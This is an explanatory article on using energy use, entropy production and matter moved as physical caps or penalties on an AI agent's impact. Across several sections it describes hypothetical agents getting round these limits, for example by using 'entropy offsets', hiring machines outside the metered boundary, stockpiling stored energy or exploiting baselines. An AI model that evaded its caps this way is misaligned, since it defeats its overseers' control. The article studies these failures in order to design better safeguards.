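# Physical Proxies for AI Impact: Energy Use, Entropy Production and Matter Moved

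## Why limit an AI agent by physical quantities

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's movements or a software assistant's commands, to reach a goal. Even when designers describe the goal correctly, the agent can cause damage they didn't want, because the goal concerns one small part of the world and the agent's actions affect much more of it. An impact measure assigns a number to how much an agent's behaviour changes the world. Designers can use that number to penalise the agent for large changes or to forbid them.

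Most researchers who design impact measures compare states of the world, or the options that remain open in them. A few people have proposed the cruder approach of measuring the energy an agent uses, the entropy it produces or the matter it moves. These quantities are physical proxies, meaning that they stand in for a judgement about what matters to people. They are attractive because people can read an electricity meter, for example, without agreeing on what is valuable, but such readings may have little to do with harm.

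### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal but that its designer did not ask for. The usual example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom keeps hauling pails until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the story in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, told it more fully a year later in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

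In Soares's version, Mickey writes a computer program for the broom. The program gives an outcome a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It then predicts the expected score of each available action and picks one with a high expected score. Since the score is either 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Part of the trouble is that Mickey left out other things he cares about, such as the floor and people's lives. Soares adds some of the many missing terms, such as minus 10 for a flooded workshop and minus 1,000,000 for a death. But the broom would fetch too much water even with a modest goal, because a probability never quite reaches 1. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another pail still helps a little, since there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The extra pail doesn't lower the broom's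 only score, so the broom fetches it.

Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general statement of the problem. When a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The amount of water on the workshop floor is a variable that the objective leaves out.

### Penalties and caps

Yudkowsky's next step was to subtract a term for impact from the broom's score, so that the broom would prefer to fill the cauldron with the least other change to the world. In general form, the agent maximises

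R − λd

Here R is the reward, the agent's score for the task. The impact measure gives d, which is how far the world has moved from a baseline. The baseline is the state or course of events that designers use for comparison, often what would have happened under the null action (doing nothing). The agent loses λ (lambda) points of reward for each unit of impact, where λ is zero or positive, so the penalty is λd.

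The other use of an impact measure is a cap. The agent maximises

R subject to d ≤ B

where B is a fixed upper limit in the same units as d. No plan with a larger impact is permitted, however well it scores.

Suppose d is energy in megajoules and the broom has three plans. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on λ.

| Plan | R (chance the cauldron is full) | d (megajoules) | R − λd at λ = 0.00001 | at λ = 0.01 | at λ = 20 |
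|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron once | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.998999 | 0.998 | −1.001 |
| Keep pouring | 0.9999 | 50 | 0.9994 | 0.4999 | −999.0001 |

With the tiny λ the broom still floods the workshop, with the middle value it fills the cauldron and leaves the floor dry, and with the large value it does nothing. A cap B anywhere from 0.1 megajoules to just under 50 also produces a full cauldron and a dry floor here.

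Under a penalty, an agent will cause any amount of impact for a large enough reward. If continuing to pour were worth 1,000 points, a penalty of half a point would not stop the broom, but a cap would. However, a capped agent has no reason to save energy below the limit. Given a cap of 40 megajoules, the broom will use all 40 if that makes a full cauldron even slightly more likely.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain how a penalty on impact is mathematically related to a limit on it. In constrained optimisation, the penalty weight λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the best plan under the penalty is also the best plan under the limit. They also point out that λ generally has to convert units. This is a nuisance for a physical proxy, because somebody has to decide how many points of reward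 to deduct per joule. A designer who sets a cap can state it in joules and leave the reward unchanged.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought the idea to a wider machine-learning audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. They suggested penalising "change to the environment" or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which is effectively a cap. They left open how to define change, and observed that even a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes it.

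That was a decade ago, and most of the research it encouraged did not involve physics. Lindner and colleagues review the main approaches. One method penalises an agent for making states of the world unreachable, and another penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Much of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong. The reading list in its *Impact Regularization* consists mostly of posts from 2018 to 2020, with a handful from 2025 and 2026.

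### Why designers wanted a value-neutral measure

Amodei and colleagues argued that designers cannot foresee every accident an agent might cause and set a penalty for each. Designers could list things the agent must not damage, and subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might still short out an electrical socket or gouge the walls.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a fuller argument. Which parts of the world matter depends on human values, and a description of those parts would be long, with boundaries that shift from case to case. A list of forbidden damage also permits any damage that nobody thought to include. This problem grows with the agent's abilities, because each new ability allows kinds of damage that nobody had reason to list. In the entry's example, an agent is told to paint all cars pink. Few people would think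 to forbid paint made of self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the cars are painted. An agent that tried to disturb less of everything might avoid that paint even without a rule against it.

Researchers want a value-neutral measure of impact, one that designers can define without reference to what anyone wants or considers harmful. They hope that "change little" is simpler than "do nothing bad", and so easier to write down or to teach. People have also already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. Amodei and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues both rely on this argument, which seems right on average but is much less reliable for any particular act.

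Physical quantities are about as value-neutral as a measure can get. A joule counts the same in a hospital as in a landfill. Arbital's entry considers how far all atoms move compared with the null action, and describes several ways this measure can go wrong.

Some researchers doubt that any value-neutral measure of impact can work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan described someone who deliberately steers the climate so that a hurricane hits an important city, which ought to count as a side effect. But ordinary movements also disturb the weather, and Filan asked what separates the two cases other than that people care about one of them. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed impact measures, answered that a measure probably cannot be both value-neutral and useful, and credited the point to researcher Rohin Shah.

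Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly argue that a measure of impact must include some idea of what matters. They use an example of Stuart Armstrong's, in which an agent calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and that the planets' orbits will differ noticeably in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. But Naiff and Goel think the idea of what matters can be much simpler than a full account of human values, because people who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is big. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

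A physical proxy can be wrong about the impact of many acts and still be useful, provided that the disasters people fear are physically far larger than the tasks they want done.

### The Strawberry Problem

Yudkowsky devised a test case for the kind of agent that would need such a limit. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the AI must place two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else.

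In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares explains the purpose of each part of the wording. No one today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that did so would have to be very capable. If it made strawberries rather than something of its own choosing, its designers would have shown that they can direct it. If it then did nothing else, that would be evidence that it accepts human correction, or that it understands very well what people mean by inaction.

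An impact measure is meant for the last part, "nothing else". Like the broom that keeps filling the cauldron, a very capable agent might take over laboratories, power stations and finally whole countries to become a little surer of the result. "Nothing else" cannot be literal, because the agent needs atoms to make the strawberries and electricity to run the equipment. People want the agent to do nothing else drastic, and a physical limit would define "drastic" with a number. A laboratory that draws 100 kilowatts for a month uses about 260 gigajoules, while humanity uses roughly 600 billion gigajoules a year. There appears to be plenty of room for a cap between those figures.

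Soares expects little from training an agent to have a low impact, because he thinks it will keep its abilities in new situations but lose its restraint. His argument applies less to a cap enforced by outside equipment, such as a fuse or a metered supply, but that equipment limits only the energy that passes through it.

### Energy, free energy and entropy

In physics, work is what a force does when it moves something. Lifting a one-kilogram bag of sugar by a metre takes about 10 joules of work. Energy is the ability to do work and is also measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows from one place or form to another. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules.

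Those joules still exist after the tea has gone cold. The Feynman Lectures on Physics, in *Conservation of Energy*, describe the total amount of energy as a quantity that stays the same through every natural change, with no known exception. The lectures compare it to a child's building blocks. Some blocks are hidden in a closed box or under dirty water, but the child's mother can account for them by weighing the box and measuring the water level, and her total is always the same. The kettle's energy is now in the air and walls of the kitchen, which are very slightly warmer.

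That warmth can't boil a second kettle, however. The energy is all still there, but it has spread out until the walls are at nearly the same temperature as their surroundings. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. The electricity going into the kettle was almost entirely free energy, while the faint warmth in the walls contains almost none. When people say that a machine uses up energy, they mean that it uses up free energy, or what the teaching site FT Exploring calls the energy's "usefulness".

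VOER's introductory text *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* describes entropy as a measure of how much energy is not available to do work, and also as a measure of disorder. By the second law, the total entropy of a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings never goes down. For example, ice melts in a warm drink, but the drink does not separate back into ice and hot water.

Engineers can calculate how fast a process produces entropy. For example, an electric heater that draws 2,000 watts in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) turns electricity into room-temperature heat. Its entropy production is 2,000 divided by 293, or about 6.8 watts per kelvin.

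A limit on an agent's "energy use" needs a careful definition of that term. An agent cannot change the world's total energy, so a cap on changes to that total would never restrict it. A workable cap has to cover the energy the agent draws or converts, the free energy it consumes, or the entropy it produces.

### Two tests

A limit on an agent's impact has to prevent disasters and still allow useful work. A cap of zero prevents every disaster the agent could cause by acting, and an infinite cap permits every useful task. To do both, the cap B must be at least as large as the impact of every task people want done and smaller than the impact of every disaster. Such a B exists only if every disaster has a higher measured impact than every useful task.

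Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which a physical proxy fails. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste that the plant releases. Several reactions yield the product, some giving off harmless waste such as oxygen and others giving off poison. If the reaction with the least waste by mass happens to be a poisonous one, the penalty pushes the system towards it. Raising λ does not remove the risk of a toxic release until λ is high enough to shut the plant down. The proxy fails because mass, though easy to measure, does not distinguish oxygen from poison.

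An email takes almost no energy to send and moves almost no matter, yet it can order a missile launch or persuade someone to release a pathogen. It is unclear whether a cap on energy use or matter moved could block that email and still let a robot carry a bucket of water.

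## Choosing what to measure: energy, entropy or matter

To cap an agent's physical effects, a designer first has to choose a quantity and define it exactly. The electricity an agent draws differs from the free energy it consumes whenever a machine burns fuel or stores energy. Entropy production is almost the same as free energy consumed. The movement of matter is a separate quantity that ranks ordinary actions in a different order.

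### Energy

The energy a machine draws is its power added up over time:

E = ∫ P dt

Here P is power in watts, t is time in seconds and E is energy in joules. When the power is constant, energy is power multiplied by time, so the 2,000-watt kettle uses 360,000 joules in three minutes. When the power varies, an electricity meter keeps a running total of the energy used, usually in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

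An electricity meter's reading can be lower than the free energy a machine consumes if the machine also burns fuel, or higher if the machine stores part of what it draws. A battery charger, for example, transfers most of the free energy it draws to the battery. The free energy consumed is all the free energy that goes in, minus whatever remains in the products and any useful work the machine has done.

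Engineers use the word exergy for free energy relative to the surroundings. Anacleto (2023), in *Lost work and exergy*, gives a formula for a system that exchanges no matter with its surroundings:

X = (U − U₀) − T₀(S − S₀) + P₀(V − V₀)

U, S and V are the system's current internal energy, entropy and volume. U₀, S₀ and V₀ are their values once the system has reached the temperature T₀ and pressure P₀ of its surroundings. X is the maximum useful work that could be extracted from the system as it reaches that state.

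When a kettle boils a litre of water in a kitchen at 20 °C, heating the water by 80 degrees takes about 335,000 joules, which is U − U₀. The water's entropy rises by 4,186 × ln(373/293), or about 1,010 joules per kelvin, and multiplying that by 293 kelvin gives 296,000 joules. The volume hardly changes, so X is about the difference, 39,000 joules. The kettle drew 360,000 joules, so it has already consumed about 321,000 joules of free energy, and the remaining 39,000 are lost as the water cools.

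### Entropy production

A machine's entropy changes when heat crosses its boundary and when irreversible processes, such as friction, happen inside it. Longaresi and Campos (2022), in *Evaluating the Gouy-Stodola Theorem in Classical Mechanic Systems*, derive this balance from the second law:

dS/dt = Σ Q̇/T + σ, with σ ≥ 0

S is the machine's entropy in joules per kelvin. Each Q̇ is a heat flow in watts, positive into the machine and negative out of it, and T is the temperature at which that heat crosses the boundary. The last term, σ, is the entropy production in watts per kelvin. A machine's own entropy can fall, as it does inside a refrigerator, but σ is never negative.

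Once the 2,000-watt room heater has warmed up, its own entropy stays constant, so dS/dt is zero and the balance gives the same 6.8 watts per kelvin as before.

The Gouy–Stodola relation connects this number to energy. Suppose a machine takes in heat Q from surroundings at temperature T₀, does work W, and changes its own energy by ΔE.

1. Because energy is conserved, W = Q − ΔE.
2. By the entropy balance, ΔS = Q/T₀ + S_prod, where S_prod is the total entropy produced. Therefore Q = T₀ΔS − T₀S_prod.
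3. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = T₀ΔS − ΔE − T₀S_prod.
4. The machine does the most work when it produces no entropy, so W_max = T₀ΔS − ΔE.
5. Subtracting gives W_max − W = T₀S_prod.

The left side is the lost work, meaning the work the machine could have done but didn't. *A visual proof of entropy production during thermalization with a heat reservoir* (2024) reaches the same result by comparing lengths on a graph.

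Lost work is the free energy the machine consumed. For the heater, 293 K × 6.8 W/K is about 2,000 watts, all the power it draws. Capping a room-temperature machine's free energy consumption in joules therefore also caps its entropy production in joules per kelvin. The conversion varies only slightly with the weather, because T₀ changes by about 11% between 0 °C and 30 °C.

When a machine is hotter than its surroundings, converting the entropy it produces into energy requires choosing between two temperatures. Anacleto points out that physicists often multiply the entropy produced by the temperature of the system, while engineers multiply it by the temperature of the surroundings. In an aluminium smelting cell at 960 °C, those conventions give 1,233 joules and 293 joules for each joule per kelvin of entropy produced. Only the engineers' convention gives the free energy consumed. Anacleto also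 argues that only the total entropy produced has physical meaning, and that how it is divided between a machine and its surroundings is a convention. A limit on entropy production should therefore cover both the machine and its surroundings.

The forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a limit of this kind. The agent predicts how much entropy its local region will produce per second if it acts, and how much if it does nothing. The difference has to stay within a fixed amount δ:

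|σ_act − σ_null| ≤ δ

This rule covers the whole region and limits decreases in entropy production as well as increases. Suppose an agent switches off a power station that turns 3 gigawatts of fuel into heat and electricity. The agent uses hardly any energy to do this, so a cap on its energy use would allow it. But the region's entropy production could fall by about 10 million watts per kelvin, which a small δ would forbid.

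### Entropy as uncertainty about goals

Some papers on AI use the word "entropy" for something that has no connection with heat. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, defines the "ethical entropy" of an AI system as

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the system is pursuing goal number i. This is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If one goal has a probability of 1, S is zero. If n goals are equally likely, S is ln n. Fadli argues that S tends to rise during training unless people keep correcting the system, and writes that the analogy with thermodynamics is "not merely metaphorical".

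The formula resembles one for physical entropy, but ethical entropy is a different quantity and doesn't involve joules or kelvins. Fadli introduces an "effective" temperature, but it is proportional to the random noise in training and can't be measured with a thermometer. Two computers could draw the same power and give off the same heat while running systems with very different ethical entropies. A system that is certain to pursue a harmful goal has zero ethical entropy, which Fadli counts as perfect alignment only if the goal is the intended one.

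Fadli's simulation doesn't connect the two kinds of entropy either. It starts with an ethical entropy of 0.32, which rises to an average of 1.69 without correction and falls to zero with enough correction. Fadli produced these figures by running the paper's equation with values meant to represent a language model of 7 billion parameters. They illustrate how the equation behaves, but they aren't evidence that real models drift in this way. A limit on entropy production in watts per kelvin wouldn't use ethical entropy or control it.

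### Movement of matter

To apply the atom-movement measure in Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital, a designer would compare each atom's position with its average expected position under the null action, and add up the expected differences:

D = Σᵢ E[ |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ]

Here xᵢ is where atom i ends up if the agent acts, x̄ᵢ is its expected position if the agent does nothing, and E means the expected value. The measure is in metres, summed over atoms. Even the null action scores above zero, because nobody can predict exactly where each molecule of air will be.

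Counting atoms favours some materials over others. A kilogram of water contains about 35 times as many atoms as a kilogram of lead, so moving the water a metre would count as 35 times the impact. Weighting each atom by its mass mᵢ removes the difference:

M = Σᵢ mᵢ E[ |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ]

The unit is now the kilogram-metre. Carrying a 10-kilogram bucket across a 5-metre room scores 50, whatever is in the bucket.

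Both formulas compare positions at a chosen moment, so the result depends on which moment is chosen. If a car drives 10 kilometres and then returns to its parking space, its final displacement is zero, although it has burned fuel the whole way. A designer could add up the distance travelled instead, but an ideal pendulum without friction would travel an unlimited distance without consuming any free energy. Longaresi and Campos calculate the entropy production of a swinging pendulum and find that it is zero in this ideal case.

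### Six actions in three units

Some everyday actions show how closely these measures correspond. The figures below include only the energy each action itself supplies and the matter it moves directly. Where the energy ends up as heat, the entropy produced is that energy divided by 293 kelvin.

**Boiling a litre of water.** The kettle again uses 360,000 joules. Someone carries the water one metre from the tap.

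**Driving 10 km.** *Environmental Impact of Generative AI*, a short brief by Sidorkin with rough figures, puts a petrol car's emissions at about 404 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, or about 2,510 grams for 10 km (6.21 miles). Burning petrol emits about 70 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of heat, so the trip uses about 36 megajoules. The car's mass is assumed to be 1,500 kilograms.

Aluminium smelters pass a current through molten material containing alumina (aluminium oxide), using carbon blocks that burn away. GIZ's *Aluminium smelting with use of low-carbon electricity* (2025), a factsheet from the German development agency, gives a global average of 14.1 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 50.8 gigajoules. It also lists 0.43 tonnes of carbon per tonne of aluminium.

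The carbon supplies energy too. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007), splitting alumina into aluminium and oxygen takes at least 8.16 megawatt-hours of free energy per tonne of metal, but only 5.11 megawatt-hours if carbon takes up the oxygen. The reaction needs 0.334 tonnes of carbon, which supplies the difference of 3.05 megawatt-hours, or 9.13 megawatt-hours per tonne of carbon. If all 0.43 tonnes burn to carbon dioxide, they supply 3.93 megawatt-hours, or 14.1 gigajoules, which brings the total input to 64.9 gigajoules.

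The aluminium retains 8.16 megawatt-hours (29.4 gigajoules) of that free energy, which would be released if the metal burned. The smelter consumes the other 35.5 gigajoules, or 55% of the input, which is close to the 50% that *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* describes as wasted heat. The matter column is based on about 2 tonnes of alumina (Australian Aluminium Council, 2024) and an assumed distance of 100 metres that the alumina and carbon travel inside the plant.

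**Opening a reservoir valve.** The table assumes a 1,000-watt motor that runs for a minute and lifts a 100-kilogram gate by a metre.

**Sending an email.** Sidorkin lists 0.02 to 0.17 grams of carbon dioxide per email and 50 to 70 grams for boiling a litre of water. If 60 grams corresponds to the kettle's 360,000 joules, each gram represents 6,000 joules and an email takes 120 to 1,020 joules. At 1 volt, 1,020 joules would push about 6 billionths of a kilogram of electrons through a circuit. The score in the table is under 0.00000001 kilogram-metres, assuming the electrons travel no more than a metre.

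**Ordering a bank transfer.** The table assumes that the order takes as much energy as an email, since both are short messages between computers.

| Action | Energy supplied (joules) | Entropy produced (joules per kelvin) | Matter moved (kilogram-metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil a litre of water | 2,000 × 180 = 360,000 | 360,000 ÷ 293 ≈ 1,230 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Drive a car 10 km | 2,510 ÷ 70 ≈ 36 million | 36 million ÷ 293 ≈ 123,000 | 1,500 × 10,000 = 15 million |
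| Smelt a tonne of aluminium | 50.8 + 14.1 = 64.9 billion | (64.9 − 29.4) billion ÷ 293 ≈ 121 million | 2,430 × 100 = 243,000 |
| Open a reservoir valve | 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 | 60,000 ÷ 293 ≈ 205 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Send an email | 120 to 1,020 | 0.4 to 3.5 | under 0.00000001 |
| Order a bank transfer | 120 to 1,020 (assumed) | 0.4 to 3.5 | under 0.00000001 |

The actions rank in the same order by energy use and by entropy production. The two measures differ much only for the smelter, which stores free energy in its product. This difference could matter for safety because aluminium powder can serve as rocket fuel, and an agent under an entropy cap could stockpile it while producing fairly little entropy. A cap on energy drawn would count the stored energy when the agent drew it.

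Ranking the examples by matter moved gives a different order. The car trip scores about 60 times as much as the smelter, although the smelter uses about 1,800 times as much energy. Opening the valve scores 100 times as much as boiling the water and uses a sixth of the energy.

The matter column also depends heavily on what a designer leaves out, such as air, which the table ignores. If fans remove an email's heat using air that warms by 10 degrees, they need 12 to 100 grams of air. Moving it 10 metres counts as 0.1 to 1 kilogram-metres, so the email could score as much as carrying the water to the kettle.

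The valve row leaves out the water that flows through the valve afterwards. Yudkowsky's measure would include it, since the water would not have moved under the null action. If a million tonnes of water ran 10 kilometres downstream, the score would rise from 100 kilogram-metres to 10 trillion.

### Which quantities can people meter?

Electricity is the easiest of these quantities to measure, but a designer still has to specify where to measure it. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* reports two figures for the same smelters, one for only the direct current used in smelting and one that also includes converting alternating current to direct current, pollution controls and other auxiliary equipment. Neither includes making the carbon blocks or casting the metal. The U.S. Department of Energy calculated that the average American grid needed about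 3 kilowatt-hours of fuel to deliver 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, so the kettle's 360,000 joules at the socket would be more than a million joules at the power station.

No instrument measures entropy production directly, so it must be calculated from the heat crossing a boundary, the temperature at each crossing point, and any change in the entropy of what is inside. For a computer in a room, this calculation adds almost no information beyond what is on the electricity bill, because nearly all the power becomes heat at about 293 kelvin. For a smelter, the calculation also requires the amount of metal produced and the amount of carbon burned.

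*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* describes its quantity as potentially "objectively measurable", which seems right for the entropy a region actually produces, given enough sensors. But the proposed limit applies to a predicted difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and sensors can't measure events that didn't occur. The post acknowledges this and requires only a reasonably accurate estimate. The limit is then only as reliable as the model used for the estimate, which the agent makes itself under the proposal.

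Atom movement has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since nobody can track every atom even in the actual world. The mass-weighted version is more practical if designers apply it to whole objects. Weighbridges, pump meters and odometers could give a rough total for a factory or a fleet of lorries.

### What happens when the physics changes

An advanced agent might revise its picture of the physical world after its designers have fixed the measure. Arbital's entry describes an agent that learns that the world consists of quarks. If its measure applies to atoms and it now believes there are no atoms, every action scores zero and the limit no longer restrains it. A badly chosen measure could also give every action the maximum score, because in quantum theory any two actions could lead to states that don't overlap at all. The penalty would then be the same for every action and couldn't influence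 which one the agent picks.

The entry's suggested repair is to define a distance between outcomes that works in any model of the world the agent might adopt. The penalty is then proportional to

E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖ ]

where o is the outcome, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and πₖ is the policy under consideration. The distance would have to come out as the movement of atoms in a model with atoms, as the movement of quarks in a model with quarks, and as something equally sensible in a model with fields. The entry remarks that this already sounds difficult, and it offers no such distance.

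Even a successful translation from atoms to quarks could change the results. In the simplest description, every proton and neutron contains three quarks, so a kilogram of lead has about as many quarks as a kilogram of water, even though their atom counts differ 35-fold. Weighting by mass creates a different problem. The quarks' own masses make up only about 1% of a proton's mass, and the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and the fields that bind them. Applying the formula literally to quarks would therefore leave out almost all of the mass, although a whole bucket weighs the same under either theory.

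The researcher TurnTrout once listed this kind of stability as a requirement for an impact measure. If an agent describes the world differently but does the same things with the same effects, it should calculate roughly the same impact. TurnTrout no longer endorses the list as a way to judge measures, but this requirement seems hard to drop for an agent that keeps learning.

Energy is a fairly stable quantity to measure, even as theories change. Physicists have redefined it several times, most famously when Einstein showed that mass is a form of energy, but those changes did not alter electricity meter readings. General relativity has no agreed definition of the total energy of the universe, but a cap on the joules that pass through a cable doesn't require one.

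Entropy is less straightforward. Physicists calculate it by grouping many microscopic arrangements of particles into one larger state, a step called coarse-graining, and then assigning probabilities. Daniel C, writing on the Alignment Forum, finds this puzzling because entropy should describe how much work a system can do, which ought not to depend on an observer's beliefs about the system. Daniel C favours algorithmic entropy, which replaces the probabilities with the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a description of the state. This still requires coarse-graining and a choice of computer, though Daniel C argues that the choice makes little difference in realistic cases.

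The dispute has no practical effect for a kettle or a smelter, because engineers agree on the values to use. It could matter for a machine that works molecule by molecule, because an agent that knows the exact arrangement of the particles can extract work that another observer would consider unavailable.

### Changes in stored data

Suppose an agent changes one bank balance in a database from 1,000 to 9,000. An electricity meter measures the energy the computer uses to write the new digit, but the reading would be the same for any other digit. If the database is stored on a flash drive, the change moves some electrons a tiny distance and barely moves any atoms.

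Physical entropy is connected to stored data. Daniel C explains the connection with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. Sorting lowers the entropy of the gas, but the demon has to record where the molecules came from, which raises the entropy of its memory by at least as much. A memory full of random data therefore has more entropy than a blank one.

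One random bit carries about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin of entropy, so filling a blank gigabyte with random data adds about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per kelvin. Boiling the litre of water produces about 16 million billion times as much. Landauer's limit, the smallest amount of heat that erasing a bit must release, is tiny because a bit carries so little entropy. When the agent swaps one digit for another that is just as predictable, the entropy of the record may not change.

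Yudkowsky's measure can register altered data indirectly, through what people and machines move as a result. If an agent edits a shipping order and a 5,000-tonne train travels 100 kilometres to the wrong city, the measure includes 500 billion kilogram-metres for the train. The agent's electricity meter would show only the energy used to make the edit.

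## Deciding which changes are charged to the agent

If an agent edits a shipping order and a train travels to the wrong city, the designer has to decide whether the train's fuel counts as the agent's energy use. Choosing a unit doesn't settle this, so the designer also has to set an accounting boundary (which equipment, region and period count towards the agent's total), choose a baseline, and decide whether to count falls in the measured quantity as well as rises.

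### The exchange on LessWrong

Most of these choices came up in a short exchange on LessWrong. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky had considered a penalty based on Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two sets of numbers that describe the world) and explained why it would fail. A user called akeshet wrote about the talk and suggested a more physical penalty, on the additional energy an agent's actions consume or the additional entropy they create. To akeshet, this penalty didn't seem to have quite the same weaknesses, and highly destructive acts typically use a lot of energy.

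Another user liked the idea but had two objections. The more light-hearted one was that a penalty strong enough to prevent bad behaviour would also make the agent drop its task and rush to turn off the stars, to stop them producing entropy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so putting it out one second earlier would save as much energy as humanity uses in about 600,000 years. An agent that earned points for reductions would therefore have little reason to do anything else.

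The obvious fix is to give the agent no bonus for producing less entropy than the world would have produced if the agent had done nothing. But the replier pointed out that "what would happen if you did nothing" is hard to define. An agent's choice follows from its code, so asking about a different choice means imagining that the same code gave a different result. Nobody has a settled theory of how to do this, and the replier suspected that any solution would involve subjective choices that match the ones people make, in which case the measure would no longer be fully value-neutral.

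The replier considered the other objection fatal. Many plans could rearrange the whole world while adding hardly any entropy. Natural and industrial processes constantly produce entropy, and an agent could reduce some of that production to compensate for its own, which the reply called "entropy offsets". A designer might try to separate changes that are the agent's fault from those that aren't, perhaps by excusing anything that would have happened anyway. This requires a model that divides the world into events such as floods and harvests, because a purely physical description includes only moving atoms. The replier expected such patches to keep failing because the agent would keep searching for gaps the designer had missed.

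### Drawing the boundary

The narrowest boundary goes around the agent's own hardware. For a program on a server, the total is the reading on the server's electricity meter. Measuring it doesn't require estimating what would otherwise have happened, and a fuse can enforce the limit. But this boundary leaves out every other machine the agent uses. An agent whose server draws 1 kilowatt could hire a fleet of excavators over the internet, and their diesel would not count towards its total.

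Companies face a similar problem when they report carbon emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, separates emissions from a company's own boilers and vehicles (Scope 1), from the energy it buys (Scope 2), and from its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). A company can lower its Scope 1 total by paying a contractor to run the boilers, and an agent whose cap covered only its own hardware would have the same incentive. Counting Scope 3 would include the contractor's emissions, but the same tonne of carbon would then appear in several companies' accounts.

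A boundary around a region includes the excavators if they work inside it, along with any fires and floods there that the agent starts but doesn't power. The agent can still avoid being charged by moving the work outside the region. A designer can enlarge the region, but then the agent's effects become tiny compared with those of sunlight. One square kilometre of ground absorbs about 240 megawatts of sunlight on average, which produces about 780,000 watts per kelvin of entropy. A 100-kilowatt laboratory adds 341 watts per kelvin, or 0.04%. That is less than a trillionth of the whole Earth's entropy production.

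A percentage limit on entropy production, meant to let one rule suit regions of any size, fails where a region produces almost no entropy to begin with. Switching on a torch in a sealed, dark storeroom at an even temperature, for example, would be a nearly infinite percentage increase. Arbital's entry on low impact describes the same problem with a proposed penalty that someone once wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction, X/Y. Yudkowsky reacted with horror because Y could get very close to zero in some imaginable worlds, and an agent with that penalty would spend all its effort on making tiny chances of an enormous penalty even tinier.

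The widest boundary covers the whole future, so it includes harms that happen late or far away, but it also includes every other effect, however small. As the entry explains, twitching a thumb moves atoms whose gravity slightly affects atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the measure simply counts how many things an act affects, every act gets the same maximum score.

Measuring joules avoids that failure, since a twitch adds very few. But it also counts the energy use that follows from benefits people wanted. If an agent cures a cancer patient who then lives another ten years, the patient's body gives off about 100 watts, or 32 gigajoules over the decade. At the world average of about 2,300 watts per person, the patient's fuel and electricity use adds roughly 720 gigajoules. The cure would use up more of the agent's budget than running the 100-kilowatt laboratory for two months.

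Arbital's entry discusses exempting all consequences of completing the task. People living longer, or noticing that their cars are pink, would then not add to the agent's impact. But if the agent painted the cars with self-replicating machines, the machines' later spread would be exempt too. A designer could exempt only the consequences people are happy with, but this requires the value judgements that the measure was supposed to avoid.

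Entropy production fails in a different way as a measure in another of the entry's examples, where an agent has to shut down a nuclear power plant and people would want it to take special care to prevent a release of radioactivity. A tight limit on both increases and decreases in entropy production would forbid the shutdown, as it would for any large power station. But a leak would hardly change entropy production, because radioactive atoms decay at the same rate and release the same heat outside the reactor as inside it.

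### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. People can measure it in advance, and nobody has to predict what would have happened without the agent. But the world also changes by itself, and this baseline charges those changes to the agent. If the agent starts at noon, its square kilometre might be absorbing 700 megawatts of sunlight. After dark, entropy production from sunlight is about 2.3 million watts per kelvin lower, and the agent could reduce its measured impact by burning fuel all night to offset the drop.

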